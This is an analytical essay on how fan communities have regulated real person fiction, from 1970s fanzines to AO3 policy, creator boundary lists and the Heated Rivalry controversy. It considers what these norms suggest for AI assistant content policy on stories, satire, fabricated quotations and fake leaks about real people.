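# Real person fiction norms in fan communities and what they teach AI content policy

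## What real person fiction is and how fans came to regulate it

Real person fiction (RPF) is fiction about real people, usually written by fans. Most of its subjects are famous, such as singers, actors, hockey players, YouTubers and occasionally politicians. Much of the genre is romance, though plenty of stories contain no romance or sex. Shipping means imagining or wanting a romantic relationship between two characters or people. Slash is fan fiction about a same-sex pairing, named after the stroke in labels such as Kirk/Spock. According to the *RPF* article on Fanlore, a wiki where fans write up their own history, the genre goes back at least to the late 1960s and is as varied as fan fiction about invented characters.

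Many RPF writers say they write about a celebrity's public persona rather than the private person. *The RPF Question*, a Fansplaining essay by a fan with some thirty years in these communities, gives the example of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton, whose fictional version "may bear little to no relationship to the real F1 champion". Some fans of the Korean group BTS speak of the "AO3" version of the singers, after the Archive of Our Own (AO3), the large non-profit fan fiction archive. Other fans reject the distinction. "Martin Shaw is a person employed as an actor," one of them wrote in 1993 about slash starring that British actor. She argued that anyone who writes him into a sex scene is writing about Shaw himself, not his profession.

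A fan who writes a love story about two popular YouTubers can post it on AO3. The committee that enforces the archive's rules wrote in AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025) that real person fiction (RPF) may be explicit or unflattering, and that its subjects need not be well known. JanitorAI, a service where people chat with AI characters, would not allow the same idea. Its content guidelines permit widely recognised celebrities but forbid any depiction of influencers, streamers and similar online personalities. Makers of general-purpose AI assistants decide how to handle such requests through a behaviour specification, a written account of what the model should and should not do. Fans have been working out their own rules for about fifty years, mostly by arguing with one another.

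### The taboo and the reasons for it

Real people appeared in fiction long before fans organised. The Brontë children wrote sagas about the Duke of Wellington and his sons, and in the 1930s and 40s an American publisher sold authorised mystery novels starring Judy Garland and other film actors. Within fandom, meaning the communities that form around a show, a band or a book, the best-known early example is "Visit to a Weird Planet", which Jean Lorrah and Willard F. Hunt published in a Star Trek fanzine in 1968. In the story, the crew of the Enterprise change places with the actors who play them. Some opponents of real person fiction have accepted it because it is a joke about a television programme. One fan called the genre "rude and intrusive" in 2005 but thought humorous stories of this type were different. Another disliked even these, arguing in 1993 that no writer can know from a few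 talk shows what goes on in an actor's head.

Slash about real people met much more resistance. By the mid to late 1970s, fans were writing it about the Star Trek and Starsky & Hutch actors and about rock stars, and sharing it privately. Women who wrote about Led Zeppelin got their stories into fanzines by renaming the musicians Tris and Alex and slightly changing the backstory. The stories drew no outcry, although according to Fanlore, everyone in that fandom knew who the names stood for.

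Readers could still tell who the characters were, but the new names kept the musicians' real names off the page if a zine reached people outside the community. They also let everyone keep claiming that fans did not write about real people. In 1985, after a slash story about real people had circulated, a fan of the British crime series The Professionals wrote that people should keep such stories to themselves, and asked of those who had to share them, "why not have the courtesy to change the names".

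Fans had a practical reason to keep actors and characters separate. Henry Jenkins, a media scholar who wrote an early study of fan fiction, recalled in a 2012 interview that slash had upset some of the actors in Blake's 7, a British science fiction series. Fans answered that they were writing about their own version of the characters, not about the actors. Stories about the actors would have made that answer false. People did slip Jenkins real person slash during his research, but they told him not to write about it because it was "the secret of the community".

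In the mid-1990s the taboo moved online more or less intact. Members of alt.tv.x-files.creative, a discussion group on the pre-web network Usenet, welcomed X-Files stories with any kink or monster in them but rebuked anyone who tried to pair the actors Gillian Anderson and David Duchovny. Fansplaining reports that some members found the idea gross, some thought it disrespectful because each actor was married, and others worried that rights holders were already threatening fan writers and that involving actors would make things worse for fans. Only the complaint about disrespect concerns the actors themselves.

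In the mid-1990s, someone put the actress Tori Spelling into a story based on the vampire series Forever Knight, and she threatened to sue the university whose server hosted the mailing lists. Nobody went to court, but the lists on that server then forbade stories about any real person without that person's specific written permission, and many new lists elsewhere banned RPF outright as a precaution. Fanlore suggests the episode may have kept fiction about actors underground for several more years, which is plausible, though it infers motives from what fans remembered afterwards.

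### How the taboo gave way, and came back

Fandom then grew too quickly for existing members to teach newcomers its norms. Cynthia Jenkins, speaking in the same 2012 interview as Henry Jenkins, said that a convention of a hundred fans could absorb ten newcomers without letting them decide what the convention was, but online a hundred thousand people could arrive at once. Older members had treated the line between character and actor as obvious, and now people were writing about actors "with no sense that there could be a line".

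A dispute on one mailing list in January 2000 fits her account. On 24 January the owner of RareSlash, a list for uncommon pairings, announced that stories about real people would be welcome if writers labelled them properly. Several members threatened to leave and to pull their work from the list's archive, and the owner backed down. Neither side had persuaded the other, and on 26 January a spin-off list, RareSlash-X, opened without the ban on such stories.

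By the middle of 2001, according to Fanlore, RPF had reached a tipping point. The main cause was popslash, fiction about boy bands such as 'N Sync and the Backstreet Boys. Fanlore's *Timeline of RPF* calls it the first RPF fandom of truly major size, busiest from 2000 to 2003. Boy bands suited the argument from persona because record labels had so plainly manufactured the personalities. But Fansplaining describes popslash as often a way to explore what the "real" people behind the manufactured image might be like, which is hard to square with that argument. Fans were also moving to the blogging site LiveJournal from moderated lists, where an owner could enforce a ban, and organised opposition declined.

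With the Lord of the Rings films, fans extended this tolerance to stories about actors, whom the older rule had covered. The young cast had spent two years together in New Zealand, and the studio released a lot of behind-the-scenes footage. Some stories had the actors fall in love on set, and others made them waiters or boarding school teachers. Such stories would have drawn a rebuke in the X-Files group a few years earlier, but their writers were now mostly left alone. The same fandom did, however, coin "tinhat" for fans who believed that an imagined couple was real and hiding their relationship.

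Acceptance was patchy even then. FanFiction.Net, then the largest online fan fiction archive, removed all its RPF in 2002. At the end of the decade, the Twilight fandom was openly fascinated by Robert Pattinson and Kristen Stewart as a couple, but one writer shared her story about them only as a Word document because she feared losing readers who "detest RPF". AO3 opened in 2009 with categories for RPF. During the 2010s the genre spread to One Direction, hockey players, YouTubers and American politicians, and by the end of that decade large fandoms for genre television shows normally had an RPF community alongside them.

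Wider visibility revived the argument over RPF. In 2012 a labour dispute shortened the National Hockey League season and left sports reporters with little to write about, and one player tweeted a link to a guide to slash about himself. Many hockey fic writers responded by hiding their stories behind archive locks. Fansplaining describes the current mood on Tumblr, Twitter and TikTok as hostile in places, with young fans asking anyone who likes RPF not to interact with them. It attributes this partly to crowded platforms where posts travel without their context. Cynthia Jenkins explains the collapse of the taboo in a similar way, but this time the newcomers are stricter than older fans. Jenkins writes in *An Archive Not of Their Own* that a Chinese controversy over RPF in 2020 resulted in the loss of access to AO3 in China.

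Fans' objections to real person fiction have changed less than their general attitude toward it. One fan's 2005 list already included the subject's lack of consent, invasion of privacy, similarity to stalking, and the danger that a lawsuit would shut down all of fandom.

### What the archives admit

FanFiction.Net had always refused fiction about actors, but in June 2001 it held more than 5,000 stories about 'N Sync. In September 2002 its staff announced that they would "extend the rule to all real-person stories to keep it consistent". The extension covered music groups, sports and reality television, and writers had until 12 October to save copies of their work. Staff gave no other reason in the notice, which Fanlore's *FanFiction.Net* reproduces, and did not mention privacy or harm to the people depicted. The site still bars RPF, except for fiction about professional wrestling, whose performers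 appear in character, but enforcement has been loose. By 2008 or 2009 fiction about Japanese and Korean pop groups, much of it in Indonesian, had reappeared in a section meant for screenplays. When some Indonesian authors reported it in 2011, the established RPF writers there fought back, though a few deleted their stories.

AO3, by contrast, has allowed RPF from the start. The first sentence of its *Terms of Service* includes RPF among the works the archive is a home for, and its enforcement committee reasons that "fiction about real people is still fiction". The current rule, in AO3's *Content Policy*, took effect on 19 November 2024 and states that "Creating RPF never constitutes harassment in and of itself." This usually holds even when the subject dies or is abused in the story. The limits apply to what people do with a story. Writers may not advocate real harm to a real person or publish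 private information about one, and a writer who deliberately posts a story of harm so that its subject will see it, for instance through the site's gift function, may be guilty of harassment. Names, birth dates and home cities inside the fiction do not ordinarily count as personal data.

Access to legal help may partly explain why the two archives' rules differ. In June 2000 FanFiction.Net's founder, Xing Li, was publicly asking for free legal help because the site had no money for it and traffic was growing rapidly. The Organization for Transformative Works, the non-profit that runs AO3, has legal resources and is committed to defending fanworks against legal challenges, though it does not promise to fight every case. With that kind of support, an archive can take the legal risk of allowing more kinds of work. However, FanFiction.Net's announcement does not mention legal risk, so this explanation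 is a guess about motive.

Wattpad, a commercial story platform, also carries RPF, and Fansplaining names it and AO3 among the places where the genre surfaced in the late 2010s. Wattpad averaged 75.7 million monthly users worldwide between February and December 2025. Its moderators do more to sort content than AO3's do. According to Wattpad's *Transparency Report* (2026), they check a reported story against the company's guidelines and the law, then leave it up, mark it as mature or remove it.

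The Pudding (2024), which publishes visual essays based on data, analyzed eleven years of AO3 statistics compiled by a fan and found that two of the archive's top 20 pairings were RPF. AO3 then had over 7 million users and more than 13 million works. The ranking is a rough measure of how prominent RPF is because it doesn't measure RPF's share of the archive, and a fandom that spreads its stories over dozens of minor pairings would hardly appear in it.

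### Who makes the rules

An archive's terms of service cover only what may stay on the site. AO3 does not screen works before they appear, and it leaves most questions of taste to its users. Fan communities have set further rules through moderators and custom. Tallific, a mailing list for Metallica fiction founded in 1999, had a "No Wives" rule, in line with a common view that relatives who are not famous are off limits. Writers about other bands included wives and girlfriends, sometimes arguing that the wives were well known themselves. In 1996 a fan named Sandy Herrold described how a rule of this kind can form. Someone had put a fellow fan, under her full name, into a sexual story about the Professionals characters. After a small outcry, most people eventually concluded that doing this to an acquaintance without telling her was "inappropriate at best".

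Individual writers make the remaining decisions through the tags and notes they attach to a story. AO3 asks them to distinguish fiction about an actor, such as Chris Hemsworth, from fiction about the character he plays, so readers can filter out whichever they do not want. In 2020, one writer added a note to their five-year-old romance about two members of One Direction. The writer said they no longer agreed with RPF and asked readers to consider whether they would be comfortable reading such a story about themselves, but left the story up.

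Fans therefore have many different norms about RPF, and they contest nearly all of them. The evidence about these norms is also uneven. Some ethnographers have described single communities closely, but scholars have long paid more attention to fiction about invented characters. Fans have written many essays and recollections, but they write as participants and often as partisans. Fanlore preserves dozens of dated statements for and against RPF, most of them from between 1992 and 2005, but its editors chose them, and the wiki reports that "most fans agree" on a point without a count to support it. Archive rules are precise, but they record what a platform will host, which may be far from what its users approve of. There are few surveys. AO3's enforcement committee reports that over 15% of the complaints it receives each year concern material that users find offensive but the rules allow. The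 committee lists RPF that is explicit or shows people in a bad light as one kind of such material, but gives no separate figure for it.

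## Fiction about a person and claims about a person

The main defence of RPF builds on the distinction between a celebrity's persona and the private person. Step by step, the argument runs:

- A celebrity's public persona is already a constructed character.
- A writer who labels a story about that character as fiction asserts nothing about the private person.
- The writer therefore neither lies about that person nor intrudes on them.

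This is a good answer to the charge of lying but a much weaker one to the charge of intrusion, because people can intrude on someone without saying anything false.

### The persona as a character

Boy bands, with their manufactured personalities, most clearly support the idea that a persona is a character. In *'I'm Jealous of the Fake Me'* (2006), Busse, writing as both a scholar and a popslash fan, cites Justin Timberlake of 'N Sync's remark that his life in the media was more interesting than his actual one.

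Fans then build on what the record company made. They use interviews, concert footage, rumours and one another's accounts of meeting the star to assemble a canon, the shared set of facts that their stories draw on. Busse's *My Life Is a WIP on My LJ* adds that something becomes canon once fans agree to treat it as fact, whether or not it is true.

Jennifer McGee, an early scholar of the genre, also separated the persona from the human being who shares its name. According to Fathallah (2018), in *Reading real person fiction as digital fiction*, McGee described writers who compared celebrities to the gods and heroes of older myths, though she argued that RPF treats its subjects as means and not as ends in themselves. Some fans have put the defence into their stories. In a 2008 comic story about the band Panic! at the Disco, one member draws a picture book about the others, and the drummer complains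 about how he looks in it. The artist replies, "It's not really you," and says it is just someone who vaguely resembles him and has the same name.

But most RPF goes beyond the star's public persona. Busse distinguishes the real star, whom fans can never know, from the star's public performance and from the private life a writer invents. A romance set in a hotel room after a concert belongs to that invented private life. In a 2005 essay excerpted in Fanlore's *Real Person Fiction (Fanfic Symposium essay)*, she calls the public persona the whole of RPF's canon but admits that writers search it for gaps "in order to glimpse the 'real' person underneath".

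One fan had tried to resolve the ethical problem by calling the genre "casting", arguing that a writer gives Orlando Bloom or Elijah Wood a role, as a film director would, and uses the name only to evoke a face. Busse replied that this avoids the problem by ignoring that the people are real. Casting does seem a fair description of stories that turn actors into waiters or boarding school teachers, but it fits badly when the writer wants to know what the actor is like off camera.

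Fathallah doubts that the persona and the self are separate. She studied fiction about emo bands, whose members blogged on the same site where fans posted their stories, and argues that a musician's online presence and his offline self help to create each other. Writers in that fandom sometimes opened a story with the words "Back button, Pete", addressed to Pete Wentz of Fall Out Boy. Fathallah thinks they were speaking to a partly fictional Wentz whom he and his fans had created together. But a fictional character would not need the warning, so a writer who includes it, even as a joke, has allowed for the possibility that the real Wentz might read the story.

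The premise also permits too much, because if having a constructed persona made someone an acceptable subject for fiction, anyone with an online account would be one. Busse points out that everyone who posts online performs a persona, and in 2002 fans wrote slash about one another for a challenge called "Slashing the Slasher". But most fans in the 1996 dispute over a story about an acquaintance did not think everyone was an acceptable subject. YouTubers pose a different problem for the argument because, as Fansplaining observes, they seemed to offer their "real" selves as the main attraction. So when fans accept a story about a pop star and reject one about a classmate, something other than the persona must explain the difference, and fame is the obvious candidate.

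### What a label does

The claim that labelled fiction asserts nothing is stronger. A tabloid reporter who writes that two singers are secretly in love wants readers to believe it. Busse notes that popslash writers declare their stories to be invented and keep them apart from rumour. The fan Marythefan described the understanding among them as a veil between fantasy and reality: "it's transparent, but it's still a veil". Fans could announce that two members of 'N Sync were obviously sleeping together, and everyone in the conversation took it as part of the game. When Marythefan wanted to say what she really thought about the two men, she made it clear that she was no longer playing.

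The sheer number of RPF stories also makes it hard to mistake any one of them for a report. Popova's *When the RP gets in the way of the F* takes up the scholar Melanie Piper's comparison of RPF with film biographies. A biopic is often the only dramatised account of a person that its audience will see, so viewers tend to take it as roughly true. A fan reads one story among hundreds or thousands about the same celebrity, and they contradict one another, so they can't all be right.

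By this measure, the film industry takes greater liberties than fans do. Mark Zuckerberg said of *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about the founding of Facebook, that he wished "nobody made a movie of me while I was still alive". Cummings (2025) notes in *Real enough* that the public largely accepts such films, although producers now face more attempts to sue them for defamation.

None of this answers the charge that real person fiction is intrusive. In October 2004 someone leaked photographs from a private party of the Lord of the Rings cast. Fans who had been writing fiction about the actors' private lives argued over whether they should look at the pictures. According to Busse, the consensus was that looking violated the actors' privacy. One fan, Hope, suspected that looking had no direct effect on the actors, and that the pictures troubled fans because they were so plainly personal.

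Most of these fans thought it was wrong to look at a genuine photograph, even though looking at one makes no claim. They were relying on the rule that writers may use only what the subject has made public. The persona argument depends on this rule, but the rule is missing from it. A writer can follow the rule and still invent a sex scene, and the subject can object to the scene without thinking that anyone believes it.

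### The hockey case

In August 2015 a newspaper in Buffalo, New York, reported that police were investigating a rape allegation against Patrick Kane, a Chicago Blackhawks star. In early November news reports said that his accuser had stopped cooperating, and two days later the authorities closed the investigation without filing charges. Kane was half of a long-popular pairing in hockey RPF, which had nearly 11,000 works on AO3 by January 2016. Popova belonged to that community and studied what its members wrote on Tumblr and AO3 during those months.

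Around two thirds of the active authors left. One writer, whom Popova calls oddish, explained that she had always kept "two very different Patrick Kanes in my mind", a flawed but lovable character whom fans had created together and a man she could not know. If the persona argument described how fans actually read, news about the man should not have affected the character. But oddish stopped writing about the character, while stressing how uncertain the facts were.

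Another fan, voltorb, defended carrying on. She enjoyed watching clever women take over a macho sport and fill it with kinder men, and she thought this subverted the culture that others wanted to abandon. But her defence also depended on comparing the characters with the real sport.

The writers who stayed struggled to write about the 2015 allegation. After reports about Kane's drunken weekend in 2012, which led to no charges, many of them had written stories in which his teammate Jonathan Toews helps him grow up. Popova found no such redemption stories about the allegation. In the few stories that mentioned it, the fictional Kane briefly denied it, and no story depicted the events of that August. Popova calls the summer an "unfillable gap" in the canon.

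Nobody in Popova's account had mistaken these stories for news. But oddish admitted that she had been "selfishly pleased" when the real Kane seemed to be maturing as the fictional one did, and Popova argues that the gentler character had changed how fans saw the player. People can know that a story is invented and still think better of the man in it, or presumably worse. Popova drew mainly on her own contacts in one community at a moment of crisis, so her study cannot establish how common this is. It does show that labels and an explicit belief in two separate Kanes were not enough to stop the fictional one from affecting how fans saw the real one.

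### When shippers become believers

Oddish never thought her stories were true, but some fans, known as tinhats, believe that the couples other fans imagine are real. The name was first given to Lord of the Rings fans, some of whom were convinced that Elijah Wood and Dominic Monaghan were together and that the studio, New Line Cinema, was forcing them to hide it. In the 2010s a much larger group came to believe the same of Harry Styles and Louis Tomlinson of One Direction, a pairing known as "Larry". These fans searched lyrics and facial expressions for proof. Both singers often denied it, but the denials didn't persuade people who thought the band's management was making the men lie. Fans who only wanted to write stories came to call themselves "Larry shippers" to distinguish themselves from the believers, who were called "Larries".

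These beliefs have led to harassment. Fansplaining reports that tinhats harassed staff at the church where the Outlander actress Caitríona Balfe had married, to try to prove that the marriage was fake. Others decided that Benedict Cumberbatch's marriage was a sham and that his children did not exist.

The evidence that the fiction is to blame for tinhats' beliefs is thin. Tinhats mostly study interviews, red carpet photographs and video clips, which fiction writers also use, and plenty of people write the stories without believing them. Fansplaining gives no figures for how many believers began as readers of fan fiction. The celebrity press also encourages such theories. It promoted Robert Pattinson and Kristen Stewart as a couple while they were filming Twilight, and they turned out to be a couple, which encouraged later theorists.

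The persona argument can accommodate tinhats up to a point. It defends Larry shippers but not Larries, because only Larries are making a claim about two real men. But both might post "Larry is real", the shipper as a joke among friends and the Larrie in earnest, and a stranger couldn't tell them apart. Marythefan's veil works only for people who know it is there. During the pandemic, a wave of young fans discovered One Direction through old clips, and some of them became Larries.

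### Disclaimers among Taskmaster fans

Fans have long tried to make clear that their stories are fiction by adding disclaimers. In 2005 a fan who had written a slash novel about the Beatles warned other Beatles fans that "unless you're a slash reader, this is not for you". Her note was meant to turn away people who didn't know the conventions.

Balser, in *Real Person Fanfiction and the Construction of the (Un)ethical Fan* (2024/25), argues that disclaimers now serve a different purpose. She studied fans of Taskmaster, a British comedy show in which Greg Davies sets absurd tasks for comedians and Alex Horne plays his submissive assistant. The two men flirt on screen and have discussed the resulting fan fiction on air. When Balser wrote, AO3 held just under 1,500 Taskmaster works, and just over 1,000 of them paired the hosts. She read only the works that the hosts had mentioned, the top fifteen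 by comments and by kudos (AO3's version of a "like"), and others that fans often discussed. She focused on the stories' tags, authors' notes and comments, and on conversations on social media.

Balser found near-universal agreement that the stories concern the hosts' Taskmaster personas, not the men themselves. Writers said so repeatedly in disclaimers. One called her work "a 100% made up, very fake story for funsies", and others began with "as always" or "as usual". Balser thinks these disclaimers are arguably unnecessary by now, since readers can presume that RPF is invented. She suggests that if anyone should add a note, it is the rare writer who believes the story really happened. The disclaimer mostly distances its author from the kind of fan who can't tell fiction from reality. It shows outsiders that the writer knows the difference and other RPF fans that she is following the rules.

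Fans managed their reputations in other ways. About five percent of the works carried a tag asking Horne not to read them, and some writers turned it into a dare or told him to send money if he did. Balser interprets these jokes as a way of making him share the responsibility. Other fans made an exception for Taskmaster, saying that RPF was normally a squick for them, a fan term for personal distaste without moral condemnation of others. One Reddit user who felt squeamish about the genre called Taskmaster stories "the most ethical RPF I can imagine" because Horne seemed to be encouraging the writers.

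The study has limits as evidence about disclaimers. Balser doesn't count how many works carry them or test what readers learn from them. Her sample favours prominent stories, including some that the hosts had singled out, whose authors had unusual reasons to explain themselves. Taskmaster is also an easy case for the persona argument, because the hosts play exaggerated versions of themselves. Still, her reading of the notes is persuasive, because a writer who says "as always, this is not real" probably assumes readers already know that.

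The same thing could easily happen to labels on AI output. Someone who asks an assistant for a story about a singer already knows it is fiction. If the company attaches the same disclaimer to every such story, the disclaimer mainly shows that the company is being careful. People who come across the text later, after the user has pasted it elsewhere, do need the disclaimer, but they won't see a notice that appeared only in the chat window. Unlike AO3 readers, they also won't have many other stories alongside it that contradict it.

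A label in the title or opening lines is more likely to stay with the text. Balser's point about the rare believer also suggests that when a story mixes real and invented events, readers would learn more from a note on which parts are real than from another reminder that it is fiction.

### Story, satire, false quotation and fake leak

A hypothetical singer, Ines Marlow, cancels a tour without giving a reason. A fan posts a story on AO3, tagged as RPF, in which Marlow lies awake in a hotel room and realises that she can't face another night on stage beside the guitarist she loves. In the last scene she tells him, "I cancelled it because of you." The story offers an explanation for a real event, but readers can tell that the fan made it up from the archive, the tag, and the private thoughts that no reporter could have known.

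A satirical article on a humour site reports that Marlow has pulled out of the tour because she couldn't afford a ticket. Nobody is supposed to believe the reason, but the writer does mean to say that Marlow charges too much. Satire therefore makes a claim about its subject in a way that the love story does not, even though the satire's literal content is less believable.

Now suppose someone posts a photograph of Marlow with the caption "I cancelled because I can't stand my fans", in quotation marks and attributed to her. The quotation marks mean that she said these words. She didn't, so the caption is false, even if it suits her persona.

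The fake leaked interview expands the same false claim into a four-page transcript, with a date, the name of a real magazine and a moment when Marlow asks the interviewer to turn off the recorder. The word "leaked" explains in advance why the magazine never published it and why her publicist denies that it exists, so the denial starts to look like evidence, as it did with Larry.

A text can move from one of these categories to another without much rewriting. If a reader takes a screenshot of the last line of the hotel story and posts it on a gossip forum under Marlow's name, the same words become a fabricated quotation, because the post leaves out the AO3 tag and the narration that marked them as dialogue. Conversely, the four-page transcript would be a story if its author posted it to AO3 as RPF. Popova found hockey stories that set invented press reports beside scenes from Kane's point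 of view, which made the reports part of the fiction.

A story needs a fiction label more when its events are plausible. Fathallah describes a story modelled on a video game, in which Pete Wentz fights a series of rivals who burst into gold coins when he beats them. Readers would know this was fiction without a label. She also describes a story that takes real photographs by a member of the band The Academy Is... and invents the events behind them. Its author tells readers that if one musician wasn't where she put him on a given day, they should "just let it go". As Fathallah notes, readers cannot be certain that these events never happened, so without the author's note the story might pass for a memoir. Plausible satire can mislead readers in the same way. If the humour site had blamed Marlow's cancellation on exhaustion and drink, many readers would have taken the piece for news.

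A company that runs an AI assistant has some control over the label, genre and plausibility of what the assistant writes, but it usually cannot see where the user will post it. It therefore has reason to treat a request for a scene between two singers differently from a request for the same conversation as a magazine transcript with a date and a byline. The transcript could mislead people as written, though a line from the scene could also mislead them if someone quoted it out of context.

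## Consent: permission, objection and silence

A fiction label tells readers that a story is invented, but the person in it may still not want to be there. The subject of a story can be in one of four positions:

- gave permission, by telling a writer or fans in general that a depiction is acceptable
- plays along, by joking about the stories or flirting for the cameras without ever saying what is allowed
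- has said nothing
- has objected

The American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft agreed to let his friend Robert Bloch, a younger writer, use him as a character, as Cummings recounts. In a mock-legal letter of 1935 he authorised Bloch to kill him in a story, which Bloch did in "The Shambler from the Stars". Lovecraft knew the writer, knew what would happen to his character and could have refused. This is much like valid consent in medical ethics, for which *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) lists the conditions as adequate information, a voluntary choice and the capacity to decide. Hardly any subject of RPF has given permission in this full sense.

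Playing along is harder to interpret. The Taskmaster hosts joke on air about the fiction written about them. *Our fans are gonna go crazy when they know we are together* (Anglada-Pujol, 2022) describes the Spanish YouTubers El Rubius and Mangel kissing on camera and pretending to be jealous of each other. Performers who joke like this presumably welcome more jokes, but a writer who takes the jokes as permission for an explicit story is guessing. The performers may also have money at stake. Two Minecraft YouTubers, JeromeASF and BajanCanadian, sold official merchandise for "Merome", the fan name for them as a couple. YouTubers earn their living from viewers who want to feel close to them, so they may tolerate more than they otherwise would.

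Most celebrities have said nothing about the fiction written about them. Fansplaining reports that when interviewers ask, many stars say something like "it's not for me, I don't read it". That answer neither permits nor forbids the stories. A star may be silent out of indifference, on a publicist's advice, or because nobody has mentioned the stories to them. Writers rarely try to find out which, because a fan rule called the fourth wall says to keep fanworks away from the people they depict.

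### What Williams and Wennberg objected to

Hudson Williams and Connor Storrie play lovers in Heated Rivalry, a Canadian series about gay hockey players, and some fans began to pair the actors as well as the characters. Williams objected on 5 May 2026, the day after both men attended the Met Gala, writing on Threads, "RPFing gotta stop y'all". Attitude magazine reported this as a request to stop shipping the two actors (Sugg, 2026, *Hudson Williams calls for Heated Rivalry fans to stop shipping him*).

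However, he was replying to a post, not a story. The post, since deleted, contained a screenshot of his own picture from an after-party, according to PinkNews' *Heated Rivalry's Hudson Williams calls out fans shipping him with Connor Storrie* (2026). Elite Daily adds that a fan had read some Rihanna lyrics he posted as a hint that he was pining for Storrie instead of his girlfriend, Katelyn Rose Larson. George's *Has gay RPF gone too far?* describes the post as implying that his real relationship was inferior to the imagined one.

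Experienced fans would call this tinhatting, because it makes a claim about what Williams actually feels. Williams used the fan term for fiction instead, and the press blurred the distinction between tinhatting and fiction further. PinkNews defined RPF as "theorising or fantasising" that two real people are involved, which covers both people who believe in the relationship and people who write fiction about it.

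An AO3 writer who labels her work as fiction could therefore argue that Williams wasn't talking about her. She might be right, but the word he chose covers her stories, and he made no exception for them. If she wrongly assumes that he meant only the speculation, he has to put up with more stories he asked people to stop writing. That seems much more serious than her giving up one pairing unnecessarily.

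Other complaints from people around Williams have little to do with fiction. PinkNews' *Heated Rivalry fans praise Hudson Williams as he takes huge personal step* (2026) reports that the showrunner, Jacob Tierney, spoke out against racism directed at Williams, and that several cast members condemned personal attacks by supposed fans. In September, Larson put out a statement, covered in Out's *Hudson Williams' girlfriend wants 'Heated Rivalry' fans to back off* (2026). Donaldson's *Stop Being a Weirdo to Hudson Williams's Girlfriend* (2026) reports that she was complaining about fans who crossed boundaries at her workplace.

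The case of Alex Wennberg, then a centre for the Seattle Kraken, is further still from RPF, because the novels involved were about invented players. Readers of hockey romance on BookTok, the book community on TikTok, had picked Wennberg as the face of those characters and talked about his body in public, sometimes directly to him and his family. In July 2023 his wife, Felicia, complained on Instagram about the readers' sexual videos and comments. Wennberg then posted a statement saying that such comments were reaching the couple's personal accounts and amounted to sexual harassment.

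The couple were therefore objecting to remarks made to and about a real man, which would have been just as unwelcome if hockey romance novels didn't exist. Before the complaint, the Kraken had courted readers of these novels on TikTok. Fans could easily have taken the club's jokes to mean that its players were happy to join in, but a marketing department can't consent on a player's behalf.

### The streamers' lists

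Fans of Minecraft streamers tried to replace this guesswork with records. Minecraft is a building game, and its best-known players broadcast on YouTube and Twitch, often from shared servers. Shipping was popular among their fans from 2011 to 2018, and Fanlore reports that the leading creators were neutral or positive about it. Attitudes changed in 2019 with SMPLive, a server whose members strongly objected to being shipped. Their fans came to look down on shipping too, and began giving friendships platonic "duo" names. Skeppy and BadBoyHalo, whom shippers called "Skephalo", became "happy duo".

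That year fans also started a Tumblr blog called smp-boundaries. A pinned post linked to a page for each creator with their views on shipping and sexual material, and stream clips as evidence. According to Fanlore's *Dream SMP*, the blog covered the three major servers of the period. One was the Dream SMP, where more than thirty players acted out a long, partly improvised story about wars, elections and exile.

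The creators' stated wishes seem to have influenced fans. Platonic duos became more popular than romantic pairings across most of the fandom, and the main exception was a group who had said they didn't mind. Fans of Dream and GeorgeNotFound mostly kept using the romantic name "DreamNotFound", even when they meant the friendship. AO3 held 5,154 stories about that pairing in March 2021 and 6,671 by late April. Permission was only one reason for the exception. Dream was also among the most famous streamers, and many of the others were minors.

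Dream's permission was unusually explicit. In November 2020 he wrote that if picturing him and a friend as a couple made someone happier, "why should I care?" He later sent a private message to the writer of Heat Waves, which had become the most popular fanwork on AO3, praising her writing, though he had apparently not read the story. According to Fanlore's *Dream Team*, he did set a condition that fans not speculate about real life. That condition would have allowed a love story about Williams and Storrie but not the post Williams answered.

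Fans misunderstood the limits of Dream's permission. Fanlore's *Dream (YouTube RPF)* describes a Tumblr post with over 16,000 notes which falsely claimed that he had approved sexual material involving friends who were minors. The mistake may have come from his earlier remark that fans could ship him with his "friends", which didn't specify which ones. He had also said in a video that his whole group was fine with sexual content, giving permission for the other two members as well as himself.

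The lists also aged badly. Nobody has updated smp-boundaries since 2021, and fans have complained of dead links, unsourced claims and clips taken out of context. Some of the clips are older than the Dream SMP.

The streamer Eret asked fans not to ship Eret's character with friends' characters, saying there was "very little separation" between player and role. One fan objected that her subject, a soldier who turned traitor and then became king, had nothing to do with a streamer. Another pointed out that writers who claimed to be using only the characters kept borrowing details from the streamers' music and unrelated videos.

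By 2022 Eret had changed position. Eret said of the shipping, "In concept it doesn't bother me", and objected only when people carried it into real life. By then fans commonly wrote "c!Eret" for the character and "cc!" for the content creator. Someone who relied on the old blog would not have known that Eret's position had changed.

Other fans enforced creators' boundaries by calling out or harassing anyone they thought had broken one. Some cited boundaries that no creator had stated, to get rid of stories they disliked. Opponents of shipping also harassed a creator, ZombieCleo of the Hermitcraft server, until she left Tumblr in 2019.

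Viewers also attached questions about boundaries to donations during live streams, pressing streamers for immediate answers about things they might never have considered. "Leave them out of it, it's not their problem," one Tumblr user wrote of the streamers. Tubbo, another player on the Dream SMP, thought that streamers who published lists of their boundaries were showing people who hated them how to upset them. By 2023 much of the fandom on Tumblr was tired of the subject.

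These accounts come from a fan wiki that quotes mostly Tumblr users, many of whom disliked the lists, so they probably understate how often writers found what they wanted to know in a list. But they describe specific failures. The lists recorded what someone had said at one time about one kind of material, and fans treated them as permanent rules about everything.

### Whether writers need permission

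The argument that depiction needs consent starts from ordinary courtesy. Someone who wants to use a friend's divorce in a speech should ask her first, even if every word is true and kind. A love story about a real person uses their name, body and supposed desires for other people's enjoyment, while the subject gets nothing from it and may hate it. On this view fame makes no difference, because a singer who agreed to perform songs did not agree to appear in invented scenes from her private life. A writer who can't get permission should change the names or invent a character.

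Opponents reply that the rule would also end satire, unauthorised biography and most fiction about recent history. Yvonne Gonzales, a doctoral student whom George interviewed, counts Dante's Inferno as RPF because Dante put his rivals and enemies in hell, and he could not realistically have asked their permission. Under the rule, Hillary Clinton could have vetoed Curtis Sittenfeld's novel Rodham, which gives her an alternative life under her own name, and Mark Zuckerberg could have stopped The Social Network. A strict consent rule would leave only the kind of film Cummings describes, which its living subject produces and has considerable control over.

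This reply is convincing against a general rule but less so against one that covers only romance and sex, because a satirist can mock a singer's ticket prices without inventing a boyfriend for her. The narrower rule would do much less damage to satire and biography, though someone would still have to decide how to treat films such as The Social Network, which includes a sexual scene with Zuckerberg's character.

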